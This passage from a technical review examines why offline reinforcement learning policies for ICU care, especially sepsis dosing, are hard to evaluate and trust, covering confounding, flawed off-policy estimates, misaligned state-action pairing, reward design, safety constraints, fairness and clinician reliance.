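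If the records show severity, the analyst can compare patients within each severity group and get the right answer. This is the best reply to the objection, and the AI Clinician's 48 variables cover much of what makes a patient severely ill. But Gottesman and colleagues warn that this adjustment is already hard for one decision and much harder for a sequence. The morning's dose affects a patient's blood pressure at noon, which then helps determine the next dose, so the analyst has to treat blood pressure as both an outcome and a cause.

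Medical databases leave out some of the information doctors act on. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a case specific to vasopressors. Guidelines recommend raising the dose when blood pressure stays low, but doctors also stop the drug when a dying patient moves to comfort care. Across studies, doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment from 0% to 84% of the intensive care patients who died. Without a label for the goal of care, the records show some of the sickest patients getting less of the drug, and an algorithm may learn to copy this with patients whom doctors are trying to save. Excluding patients who moved to comfort care, as the AI Clinician's designers did, works only to the extent that the records identify them.

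Gaps in the records can also be informative. Doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient, so whether a result exists depends partly on how ill the patient seemed. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) treats this pattern as information to learn from. Zhao notes that filling in missing values can erase the signal or create patient histories that never happened. Zhao also notes that a recorded "action" may be a drug order, which doesn't always match what the patient received.

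Confounding also weakens the AI Clinician's second result, that deaths were lowest where doctors' doses matched its recommendations. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, observed that a patient who received 800 millilitres more than the recommended amount may have been sicker from the start. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged in their reply that they had averaged the difference in dose over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre too much and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

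### Whether similar patients received the recommended treatment

Basic importance sampling needs patients who followed the policy from start to finish, and there are very few of them. A model of how patients' states change does not need such patients. If one patient received the recommended dose at eight in the morning, and another received it at noon in the state that usually follows, the model can join the two steps into one course of treatment. The AI Clinician's table of transition probabilities works this way, but it still needs enough patients for each combination of state and action.

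Joining steps from different patients' records relies on the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the patient's current recorded state and the treatment given. If one patient had been getting worse all night and another had just arrived, the joined course may describe a patient who could not exist. Joining steps lets a model work with fewer matching patients, but it also makes the model depend more on the records being complete.

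Komorowski and colleagues checked their table by simulating 2.5 million courses of illness under the treatments doctors usually gave. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average course lasted 14.51 steps, against 14.42. The table closely reproduces the overall results of ordinary care, but this check does not test it on the recommended care, which has fewer records and no known death rate for comparison.

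Another way to improve coverage is to ask a narrower question. *OVISS*, a summary on The Bottom Line, a website that appraises intensive care research, describes an RL study of when to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already on norepinephrine. The study did not try to adjust the dose, so the only choice was to start or wait. With two options, the treatment of many more patients is likely to have matched any given rule than with 25 combinations of doses. But such a policy can guide only one of the decisions a doctor faces.

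### Whether the estimate is sound

A simple way to check an evaluation method is to try it on a policy that nobody would defend. The AI Clinician paper included one, a "zero-drug" policy that never gives fluid or vasopressors. Jeter and colleagues noticed that this policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the designers' 500 models, a result they wrote "does not pass the smell test".

Komorowski and colleagues replied that weighted importance sampling evaluates a zero-drug policy using only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest. They denied that this effect had inflated the AI Clinician's score, since the system recommends vasopressors more often than doctors give them. They added that the doctors' policy is closer to zero treatment than the AI Clinician's, yet scored lowest of the three policies. This is a good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician scored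 well by recommending no treatment. But they also concede that a score can depend on which patients the method counts, and they do not compare the patients who matched the AI Clinician's policy with the rest.

Jeter and colleagues made a related complaint, that a policy can gain by disagreeing with doctors in the hardest cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' average score. If the policy would have chosen a different treatment, that record gets almost no weight, so the death hardly affects the policy's score. Komorowski and colleagues answered that disagreement removes a record whether the doctors or the policy was right. This is harmless in a large sample with correct weights, because other patients in the same state who did receive the recommended treatment take the place of the missing ones. The complaint matters when those other patients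 are few, or were less ill in ways the state does not include.

Jeter and colleagues' attempt to rebuild the system is weaker evidence. They used records from 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, and divided the records into one-hour steps. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues reasonably objected that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one example proves little.

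In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) call for a reassessment of RL for treatment decisions. They tested unreasonable policies on a much larger scale, using sepsis records from MIMIC-III to compare ten policies on nine measures, in thirteen patient groups and with three rewards. With five random seeds, this came to 17,550 evaluations. Half of the policies were naive, such as giving random doses or giving everybody the maximum dose. One was a supervised model trained to imitate doctors. The table shows some results for a reward based on an early-warning score, where values closer to zero are better.

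| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network (RL) | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning (RL) | −4.10 | −0.71 |

The doctors' actual score was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling rated random dosing above the doctors' treatment. The doubly robust estimate rated every policy in the table far above it, including giving everyone the maximum dose. The deep Q-network, a standard RL method that estimates Q-values with a neural network, had the best scores in the table. However, it rarely agreed with the doctors (0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the imitation model), so few records can have supported its scores.

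Luo and colleagues traced part of the problem to errors in the estimated probabilities of doctors' choices. These errors were often largest for the least likely choices, and records with those choices get the most weight. Estimating a 2% probability as 1% at a single step doubles a record's weight. Calibration, a standard way of correcting predicted probabilities, made the largest weights even larger.

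The RL policies did generally beat the naive ones when the reward depended only on survival. In patients whose risk of death was falling fast but unevenly, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90 by weighted importance sampling, compared with −3.01 for the imitation model and −3.41 for the doctors. Luo and colleagues see this as a sign that RL could help particular groups of patients. They may be right, but with so many groups and measures, some policy was likely to do well somewhere by chance.

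These problems help explain why Otten and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in every article they assessed, mainly because of the evaluation procedure. The studies also differed widely in how they defined states, actions and rewards and how they evaluated the result, so their scores are hard to compare. A study with a high risk of bias could have reached its favourable result even if the policy were no better than the doctors, but the rating does not mean that the policy is worse.

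### When later events enter the patient's state

A mistake in preparing the data can spoil an evaluation before anyone chooses an estimator. According to an Emory University announcement, *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, 2026), a paper in npj Digital Medicine, shows that much of the sepsis research makes such a mistake when pairing each state with an action.

The state summarises a patient's measurements over one time window, so it is complete only when the window ends. The action is the treatment the patient received in a window, which a doctor must have chosen before the window ended. Pairing the state and action from the same window therefore treats the doctor's decision as a response to measurements that had not yet been taken.

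Suppose a patient's blood pressure is low at 8:00, a doctor starts a vasopressor at 8:30, and the pressure is normal from 9:00 until noon. The average for the window from 8:00 to 12:00 is close to normal, and the recorded action is a vasopressor. The algorithm learns from a record in which the doctor seems to have given the drug to a patient with normal blood pressure, although the drug produced the normal readings. Jeter and colleagues described this danger in 2019 as a fault of four-hour steps. Shorter windows mix fewer readings from before and after treatment, but they do not remove the problem.

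The correction is simple to make, because it only requires pairing each window's summary with the treatment given in the next window. If $x_k$ is the summary of window $k$ and $u_k$ is the treatment during that window, the correct pair is $(x_k, u_{k+1})$, not $(x_k, u_k)$. In the example, the measurements from 8:00 to 12:00 go with the treatment given from 12:00 to 16:00.

According to the announcement, 80% of the papers on RL for sepsis treatment that the team examined made this mistake, and Tang says that their own earlier work was among them. If used in hospitals, the resulting systems would recommend too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on real clinical data, a policy trained with the error did not change mortality, while one trained with the correct pairing reduced it by 8–10%. The announcement does not specify whether this reduction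 is relative or in percentage points.

The simulated deaths are better evidence of how much the error matters than of how many lives a corrected policy would save, because a simulation based on patient records can share their other gaps. The more serious finding for readers of the older studies is that ordinary testing does not expose the error, since a policy still scores well if the test data have the same misalignment. Tang describes the performance figures as "inflated" and warns that they look good on paper but would fail in practice. Clinicians and hospitals should therefore check how a study paired states with actions before giving any weight to its estimated benefit.

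Fixed time windows can cause other harm. In *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), Frost, Vaidya and Harris tested offline algorithms on a simple navigation task and on a simulator of diabetes patients. Researchers can run a policy on simulated patients and see its true results, which they cannot do with old records. Converting the data to fixed intervals made the policies perform significantly worse when run. The team suggests that the conversion creates patient histories that never happened and gives the algorithm wrong expectations about timing, and that small errors then build up from step to step. Standard OPE can miss the decline. The journal version, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, warns that falsely optimistic results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early.

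### Whether future care will resemble past care

The AI Clinician's designers tested it on a second database as well as the Boston one, a stronger check than most studies use. But Jeter and colleagues found different results in the two databases. In the Boston data, mortality nearly doubled among patients who got much less fluid than the system recommended. In the second database, getting up to 1.2 litres less made no apparent difference to mortality.

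Komorowski and colleagues replied that the Boston test set was small, with 3,417 patients compared with about 80,000, and that trials had not settled whether giving less fluid is harmful. Both points are fair, but if trials have not settled the question and the databases give conflicting results, neither database can confirm the system's advice on fluid.

The second database also represents fewer hospitals than its size suggests. Jeter and colleagues calculated that only 2.3% of its patients reached the final analysis. Komorowski and colleagues defended the exclusions by pointing out that many hospitals had not recorded infusion rates in real time, and that norepinephrine prescriptions alone had more than 10,000 different labels. Excluding unreliable records was sensible, but it means the results apply mainly to hospitals that keep good records.

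A policy can also fail in a hospital where a prediction model would work well. Zhao explains that both must remain accurate for new patients, but a policy must also remain accurate for the states patients reach after it changes their treatment. For example, if a policy starts vasopressors much earlier than doctors did, its patients may soon be in states that were rare in the old records. Zhao therefore treats how far a policy departs from past practice as a sign of how much of its proposed treatment is untested.

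Defenders can reply that all medical evidence, including evidence from trials, comes from past patients. Researchers can at least test a policy on data from later years and other hospitals. Zhao recommends this because randomly splitting one database hides differences between years and hospitals. The vasopressin study partly does this. It trained its policy on 3,608 patients from California hospitals and also used records from Boston, the UPMC hospitals and intensive care units across the United States. The four datasets span 2008 to 2023. Failure on such data is a good reason to reject a policy, but success is more limited evidence because doctors in all four datasets were working without the policy.

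### What cautious algorithms and newer checks can repair

An offline algorithm tends to choose treatments whose value it has overestimated. Suppose that all 25 actions in a state have a true value of 40, but that each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 25 estimates will typically be near 60, so the algorithm will recommend that action even though it is no better than the others. The danger is greatest for rare treatments, because their estimates have the largest errors.

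Conservative offline RL methods try to prevent this. Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to the usual prediction error, $L_Q$:

$$L_{\text{CQL}}=L_Q+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of records and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term in the brackets grows when any action has a high Q-value, and the second subtracts the value of the action the doctor took. Minimising the total therefore lowers the values of actions that doctors seldom chose relative to those they often chose. Batch-constrained Q-learning limits the choice more directly, by considering only actions similar to those in the data. Implicit Q-learning aims to learn without estimating the value of actions missing from the records.

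These methods are a real improvement where coverage is thin, but they do not solve confounding. In the invented vasopressor case, 450 patients received the drug and 550 did not, so there is plenty of data on both choices. A conservative algorithm without data on severity would therefore adjust either estimate very little, and would still learn to withhold a drug that saves lives. Zhao writes that such methods "cannot repair unidentified causal effects", meaning effects that the records could not reveal even with unlimited data.

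Better estimators have the same limit. Yu and Huang designed one to reduce variance by comparing the current value estimate with an average of earlier ones. Lower variance makes repeated estimates agree more closely, but they can all be wrong if the records omit the reason for a treatment. Zhao recommends that researchers use several estimators and report the effective sample size, the uncertainty and the results of simple comparison policies, but not treat agreement between estimators as proof, because they share assumptions.

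Some newer checks examine a policy's recommendations as well as its overall score. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* uses a counterfactual clinical audit to test how the recommended dose changes as a patient's lactate rises, a sign of worsening shock. One model lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, as if it had learned from patients moving to comfort care, and a standard error measure did not reveal the problem. A model that combined conservative Q-learning with other safeguards did not behave this way, but the comparison does not show that conservative Q-learning alone made the difference.

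An audit like this can catch a dangerous recommendation before it reaches a patient, and it needs no estimate of what would have happened under another treatment. But it can only test a policy against what clinicians already believe. Measuring how often a policy's choices match those of doctors has the same limit. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), which applies a cautious offline method to MIMIC-III, uses this as one of its three kinds of measure. A high match rate is reassuring about safety, but a policy can improve on doctors' decisions only where its choices differ from theirs, and old records offer the least evidence about those cases.

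## Choosing the goal the algorithm pursues

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of a policy's value measures only what the policy's designers chose to reward. The AI Clinician's reward depended only on survival to 90 days, so a patient who went home healthy counted the same as a survivor who needed dialysis for life.

The surveys treat the reward as a condition of trust because doctors can reasonably follow a policy's advice only if it serves aims that they and the patient accept. Doctors can usually assume that a colleague shares their aims for the patient, but they cannot assume this about a policy. Perera and colleagues write that poorly aligned reward functions harm clinicians' trust. Zhao calls the choice of reward an "empirical and normative bottleneck" because it requires both evidence about outcomes and a judgement about which outcomes matter. Neither survey cites a case of clinicians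 rejecting a system because of its reward, but the argument holds without one because a policy can pursue the wrong goal very effectively.

### How a policy can score well and serve patients badly

Nearly everyone cares about survival to 90 days, and it is easy to record. But a policy could score well on it by keeping patients alive with aggressive treatment that leaves them severely disabled, or that they would have refused. Liu and colleagues also object that deaths within 90 days depend partly on events outside intensive care.

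*medR* (Xu, Habib and colleagues, 2026), a study of reward design, shares four authors with the survey by Perera and colleagues. The researchers argue that if a patient dies 60 days after discharge, the algorithm may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. They therefore counted only deaths before discharge from intensive care. But this means that a patient who leaves the unit alive and dies on the ward the next day counts as a success.

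Organ-failure scores give feedback during treatment, so the algorithm does not have to infer which decisions mattered from the final outcome alone. The usual choice in sepsis is the SOFA score, which rates six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4. But part of the score measures treatment. In its original version, low blood pressure without a vasopressor adds one point, while norepinephrine adds three or four. A policy rewarded for a low score at the next step could therefore gain by withholding norepinephrine from a patient who needs it. Rewarding normal blood pressure can encourage overtreatment, since a large enough dose can produce a normal reading in a patient who is getting worse.

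A policy rewarded for stability can also earn more when a patient never recovers. Suppose it earns one point for every four-hour step in which a patient is stable. It earns 10 points if the patient recovers and leaves after 10 steps, but 40 if the patient stays stable without improving for 40 steps. Xu and colleagues suspect that some of the policies they tested had learned to keep patients stable rather than help them recover.

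A reward for short stays would discourage such delay, but it could encourage hospitals to discharge patients too early. Used alone, it would favour a quick death over a slow recovery. Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, used length of stay as a stand-in for quality of life because they had too little information about patients after discharge. They combined it with mortality and where patients were discharged to.

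Composite rewards like this one cover more of what matters, but their weights determine how much of one outcome the algorithm will give up for another. Suppose a designer keeps the AI Clinician's rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, and subtracts 2 points for each day in intensive care. Survival and death differ by 200 points, so a one-percentage-point change in survival is worth 2 points on average, the same as one day in intensive care. A policy that shortened the average stay by three days but caused two more deaths per 100 patients would gain 6 points per patient and lose 4, so it would count as an improvement. Few clinicians would agree to that trade, but it is easy to miss in a list of weights.

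The outcomes a composite reward omits matter as much as the weights it gives to those it includes. Liu and colleagues describe a study of morphine dosing in which the reward was highest when the patient had no pain and an acceptable heart rate and breathing rate. The policy's doses tended to be higher than the doctors' had been. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which continuous dosing relieved pain at least as well without increasing acute side effects. The reward did not count later harms such as dependence, so the policy's higher doses are not evidence that such doses are worth that risk.

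Xu and colleagues compared several reward designs on sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis, scoring every policy with a separate reward written by a language model. In sepsis, the policy trained on survival alone scored −45.3 by weighted importance sampling, the one trained on SOFA scores −13.1 and the one trained on a combination −17.7, compared with −54.5 for the doctors. They conclude that rewarding stabilisation is more reliable than rewarding the final outcome. But a policy trained for survival may do poorly when scored on a different goal, so its lower score does not show that more patients would die under it. In dialysis, the designs scored almost the same.

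### When the ranking depends on the weights

Roggeveen and colleagues measured how much the choice of reward weights can matter. They used records of 1,118 intensive care admissions of Dutch patients with COVID-19 to train models to choose a ventilator's oxygen concentration and PEEP, the pressure that keeps the lungs from collapsing between breaths. The reward had an interim part, for better oxygenation and carbon dioxide removal, and a final part, for survival, length of stay and discharge destination. Nobody knows the right balance between the two, so they trained models with six weightings, from 0.25 to 8.

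The researchers trained 69,120 models and derived two policies from each, for a total of 138,240. In the first evaluation, 17,182 policies performed well. The researchers then scored each of those policies under the five weightings the policy had not been trained on. Only 9,635 still performed well, and the other 7,547 (44%) were suboptimal. A study that used only one weighting could have published any of those 7,547 as a success.

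Zhao recommends making this kind of check a primary analysis. Zhao argues that if small changes in the reward produce very different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the goal and should not simply pick one of the policies. The check needs no new patients, but passing it is limited evidence. All six weightings combine the same ingredients, so comparing them cannot reveal an outcome that the designers left out. The evaluations also use the same records and estimator. With so many candidates and about 335 admissions in the test set, some policies probably passed by luck.

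When Roggeveen and colleagues inspected the policies that had passed, they also found that one of the best was biased against a particular combination of high oxygen and fairly high pressure. Its recommendations looked clinically reasonable, but the team thought the bias could disqualify it from use.

### Why a penalty cannot replace a prohibition

Designers often try to prevent a dangerous treatment by giving it a large negative reward. Suppose the penalty is 100 points if a certain harm occurs, and the estimated risk of that harm is 1%. The expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point. If the treatment's estimated survival benefit is worth 2 points, the net expected reward is 1 point and the policy still recommends the treatment.

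Raising the penalty to 1,000 would prevent this recommendation, but the same thing would happen with a treatment whose estimated risk was 0.1%. With any finite penalty, the algorithm can still recommend a treatment if its estimated risk is low enough. The estimates are also least reliable for rare harms. If 50 patients in the records received the treatment and none was harmed, a simple count gives a risk of zero, so the penalty has no effect, however large it is.

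Zhao therefore advises against representing absolute clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, "because optimization can trade them away". The alternative is to remove the forbidden treatments before the algorithm chooses:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\,\in\,A(s)\setminus F(s)}Q(s,a)$$

Here $A(s)$ is the set of treatments available in state $s$ and $F(s)$ is the set of forbidden ones. The Q-values must be calculated with the same rule applied to later choices. Otherwise the policy may choose a treatment now because it would work well with a forbidden one later.

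Another approach, constrained reinforcement learning, maximises the reward while keeping expected harm below a limit. This is stronger than a fixed penalty, but because the limit applies to an average, a policy that harms one patient in 100 could satisfy it even if all the harm fell on a small group. Zhao notes that such limits may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and that rules on individual actions may be necessary.

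Prohibitions also have drawbacks. Roggeveen and colleagues derived two policies for each model, one of which could change the ventilator settings by no more than one step up or down. This rule prevents sudden, unexplained jumps, but it also prevents a large increase for a patient who is rapidly getting worse. A prohibition works best where clinicians agree that a treatment is wrong and the records reliably show when the prohibition applies.

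### The hazard study of the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues tried the penalty approach on the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). The team included three of the system's original designers. With help from clinical experts, they defined four hazards, two involving too little treatment and two involving too much. They then counted how often doctors had made each of these treatment choices in the MIMIC-III records.

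| Hazard | Times the condition arose | Doctors made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

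Festor and colleagues report that doctors made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of 984,269 data points (2.2%), while the original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 (2.0%). The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous choice and retrained the system. The new version recommended 18,929 hazardous choices (1.9%), 12% fewer than the doctors made and 6% fewer than the original version recommended. The table's counts for doctors add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some choices may have met two definitions of hazardous, or the total may have been added incorrectly.

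The penalty reduced hazardous recommendations, but nearly 19,000 remained. If the rewards for survival and death still differed by 200 points, a penalty of 30 was equivalent to a drop of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The team had found by trial and error that it took a penalty this large to change the policy. A prohibition checked against each patient's measurements would have eliminated the hazardous recommendations.

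Zero might not have been the right number, however. Doctors had left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, mostly in patients who were otherwise less ill, and Festor and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have chosen to tolerate it. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, so a maximum vasopressor dose can be deliberate. The records probably also included some dying patients, despite efforts to exclude them. The study shows that the new policy breaks its designers' rules less often, but the team did not estimate whether patients would do better.

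The statistical tests comparing the original system with the doctors also overstated the certainty of the results, because they treated every data point as independent when many came from the same patients.

Festor and colleagues report improving safety without substantially impairing performance. The policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. Part of the fall comes from the penalties subtracted in the new reward, so the difference between the two values does not measure how much the change would harm patients. If the survival reward was still 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived. Adjusting fluids and vasopressors is unlikely to achieve that, which is a good reason to distrust the estimates.

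### Remedies and their weaknesses

Some faults have a mathematical remedy. Instead of rewarding a patient's condition at each step, designers can reward the change in it. They define a potential, $\Phi(s)$, which scores how well a patient in state $s$ is, and use the reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a course of $T$ steps, the terms in between cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

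The algorithm then earns no bonus for keeping a patient stable without improvement. If the potential is zero at the end of every record, the total of $F$ over the record is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy. Designers can therefore add $F$ to a survival reward to give the algorithm earlier feedback without changing which policy is best.

This solves the problem of late feedback but not the problem of choosing the goal. Xu and colleagues did not think that survival alone defines good care, so they used the change in potential as the main reward and subtracted a penalty for higher doses. The guarantee no longer applies to this reward, and what the policy is trained to achieve depends on how the designers define $\Phi$.

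Perera and colleagues want clinical experts to help design rewards from the start. One way to do this is to show them what a model recommends under a given reward, since they may recognise a bad recommendation more easily than a bad weight in the reward formula. *Trajectory Inspection* looked for cases where a model recommended unexpectedly aggressive treatment or predicted surprisingly good results, then compared the simulated course of illness with what had happened to the patient in hospital.

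Roggeveen and colleagues warn that clinical review takes a lot of time and labour. *Smart Imitator*, a paper on learning from imperfect clinical decisions, adds that experts find it especially hard to design rewards for complex diseases without a standard treatment. These are also the diseases for which researchers most want help from RL. Clinicians also cannot represent every patient's preferences. Roggeveen and colleagues suggest choosing the reward together with the patient, who may put quality of life before survival, but many patients on ventilators are too ill or sedated to take part.

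Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain the treatments clinicians chose, without asking anyone what the goal should be. *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* applied it to intensive care records. According to Liu and colleagues, the inferred reward suggested that doctors choosing a dose of the sedative propofol paid more attention to the stability of the heart and breathing than to oxygenation. The inferred reward is useful for describing practice, and doctors could check whether it matches how they make decisions.

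A serious weakness of the method is that it generally assumes the experts acted optimally, so it treats their mistakes and habits as goals. The records also fit more than one possible reward, so researchers need further assumptions to choose among them. For example, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes all treatments equally good.

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) relaxes the assumption that experts are perfect by learning from comparisons between courses of treatment. Researchers need to know only which of two courses was better, not whether either was ideal. But someone still has to decide what "better" means, and clinical notes reflect the views of the people who wrote them.

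Another option is to keep the outcomes separate. Suppose policy A has an estimated survival rate of 80% with an average intensive care stay of nine days, policy B 79% with six days, and policy C 78% with eight days. B is better than C on both outcomes, which rules out C. The choice between A and B depends on how much one values survival relative to a shorter stay. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one outcome without doing worse on another.

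Zhao prefers a frontier of policies to a single score when people disagree about the trade-off. The frontier lets hospitals and patients make a choice that the designers would otherwise make for them. However, the software still has to recommend one dose at the bedside, so somebody must choose a policy beforehand. With many outcomes, almost every policy will be best at something, so the frontier will exclude very few.

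In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez narrow the choice to rewards whose policies perform not too far from past practice and can be evaluated with confidence from the available records. This is a sensible filter for high-risk treatment, but it favours goals that are easy to evaluate, which are not necessarily the ones patients care about most.

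Researchers have had little incentive to work on reward design, because journals and conferences mostly favor new algorithms. In their position paper *Reward the Reward Designer* (2025), Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup call reward design the bottleneck for clinical RL and propose that researchers publish and benchmark it as a contribution in its own right. Zhao suggests reporting every component of the reward, its scale and timing, all constraints, and the people who helped to choose them.

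Benchmarking is harder, because ranking rewards requires a measure of a good reward. Xu and colleagues judged rewards partly by how well they tracked survival and stable organ function, and partly by how well they tracked improvement achieved with low doses. In sepsis, a reward that GPT-5 wrote from a simple prompt scored higher than their own on the first measure (0.73 against 0.68) and lower on the second (0.50 against 0.69). Which reward ranks higher overall depends on how much weight the benchmark gives each measure, so choosing the weights raises the same disagreement about goals. A benchmark could still help identify rewards that fail on every reasonable measure.

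### Whose outcomes count

A reward usually averages over patients, which can hide serious harm to a few of them. If a policy improves the outcome by 1 point for 95% of patients and worsens it by 10 points for the other 5%, the average still rises by 0.45 points. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes this failure in simulated clinical tasks, where better average performance hid worse results in rare cases with severe consequences. The simulations were deliberately artificial, so they show that the failure can happen but not how common it is in hospitals.

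Some rewards serve people other than the patient. A shorter stay saves the hospital money and frees a bed for somebody else, but the patient may be better off staying another day. Both interests are legitimate, but a clinician reading a recommendation to discharge needs to know which one the policy serves.

Unequal care in the past can bias an algorithm even when its reward looks neutral. Suppose doctors gave a treatment later to one group of patients, and fewer of them survived as a result. If the records do not show the delay, an algorithm rewarded for survival will learn that the treatment is less valuable for that group and recommend it less often. *Bias in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review of healthcare applications, warns that policies trained on imperfect records can pass on existing bias in this way. Inverse RL could make this worse by treating the unequal care as what the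 doctors intended.

Convenient substitutes for health can have the same effect. Zhao cites widely used risk scores that measured medical need by the cost of care, which built in racial disparities. If hospitals have spent less on one group than on equally sick patients in another, the first group will look healthier than it is. Those scores were predictions, whereas a policy also affects later data. If a group gets fewer resources, the records can show less benefit for it, which then seems to justify giving it less again.

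Fairness has several meanings that conflict, so designers cannot settle the algorithm's goal by adding a term for fairness. Suppose a hospital can make 100 follow-up calls, and each call has a 5% chance of preventing a readmission in group A and a 10% chance in group B. Giving all the calls to group B prevents ten readmissions on average. Giving each group 50 calls prevents 7.5. Preventing equal numbers in both groups takes about 67 calls to group A and 33 to group B, and the total falls to about 6.7.

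The right choice may depend on why calls work less well in group A. If it is because past callers did not speak the patients' language, the hospital should hire interpreters before it trains a policy on the results. Zhao recommends that researchers state which kind of equality they chose and report each group's outcomes and the uncertainty in them, because a small sample can make two groups look equal when they are not.

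## Clinician trust and the effect of explanations

A policy with a well-chosen goal does not help if clinicians ignore its advice, and it can do harm if they follow advice that is wrong. The surveys mostly discuss both problems as a matter of trust, and they most often suggest explaining the recommendations. In two experiments, researchers gave intensive care clinicians the AI Clinician's advice with and without an explanation. Clinicians in one experiment viewed the advice more favorably when it was explained, but explanations did not clearly change which treatment clinicians chose in either experiment.

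### Trust, reliance and related terms

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking clinicians. Reliance is a behaviour that researchers can observe, and it is appropriate when the clinician follows good advice and rejects bad advice. A system is trustworthy if its advice is good enough to deserve trust. Acceptance is a clinician's willingness to use the system as part of the job.

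Suppose a patient with septic shock is receiving norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and the best dose is 0.20, although in practice nobody would know this. Dr A's hospital has a dosing system that is nearly always right, and it shows 0.20. She has agreed to check it on every round, but she doubts it and leaves the dose at 0.10. Dr B's hospital has a system trained on badly prepared data, and it shows 0.40. He likes the system, uses it daily and gives 0.40. Dr C works nights at Dr A's hospital. She doubts the system and wants the unit to remove it, but she has three other unstable patients to see, so she enters the 0.20 it shows.

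| Doctor | System is trustworthy | Doctor trusts it | Doctor accepts it | Doctor relies on it | Response is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Any two columns differ in at least one row, so no two of these terms are interchangeable. Dr C has no trust in the system, but the patient still gets the right dose. Dr B's patient gets the wrong dose because Dr B trusts the system too much.

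Real clinicians can also trust a system's advice without relying on it. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to set radiotherapy doses before and after seeing an RL system's recommendations. One doctor gave the advice the highest trust score, 5 out of 5, for all eight lung cancer patients but did not change any of the doses.

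### Agreement and influence

Agreement between a clinician's decision and the recommendation is the easiest thing to count. For a diagnosis, researchers can also check both against the right answer. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians recommended a confirmatory test for an average of 51% of negative cases when the AI's prediction came with a chart of the features behind it, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score, a conventional checklist. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could see this possible drawback as well as the gain in accuracy.

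There is no known correct dose of fluid or norepinephrine to compare a doctor's decision with. A doctor who agrees with the system may have followed it or may have reached the same decision alone. Niraula and colleagues point out that if a doctor's first dose already equals the recommendation and the doctor keeps it, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence. If the recommendation is bad, a high rate of agreement means that doctors are often choosing a bad dose.

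Psychologists who study advice-taking measure influence more directly. They record a person's answer before and after the advice and calculate the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final}-\text{initial}}{\text{advice}-\text{initial}}$$

Suppose a doctor intends to give norepinephrine at 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.30 and settles on 0.15. The doctor has moved 0.05 of the 0.20 between the first dose and the advice, so the weight is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice, 1 if the doctor adopts it fully, and negative if the doctor moves away from it. It exceeds 1 if the doctor goes past the recommendation. One doctor in the radiotherapy study lowered a liver cancer patient's dose from 7 to 4 gray per session after the system recommended 4.2, which gives −3/−2.8, or 1.07.

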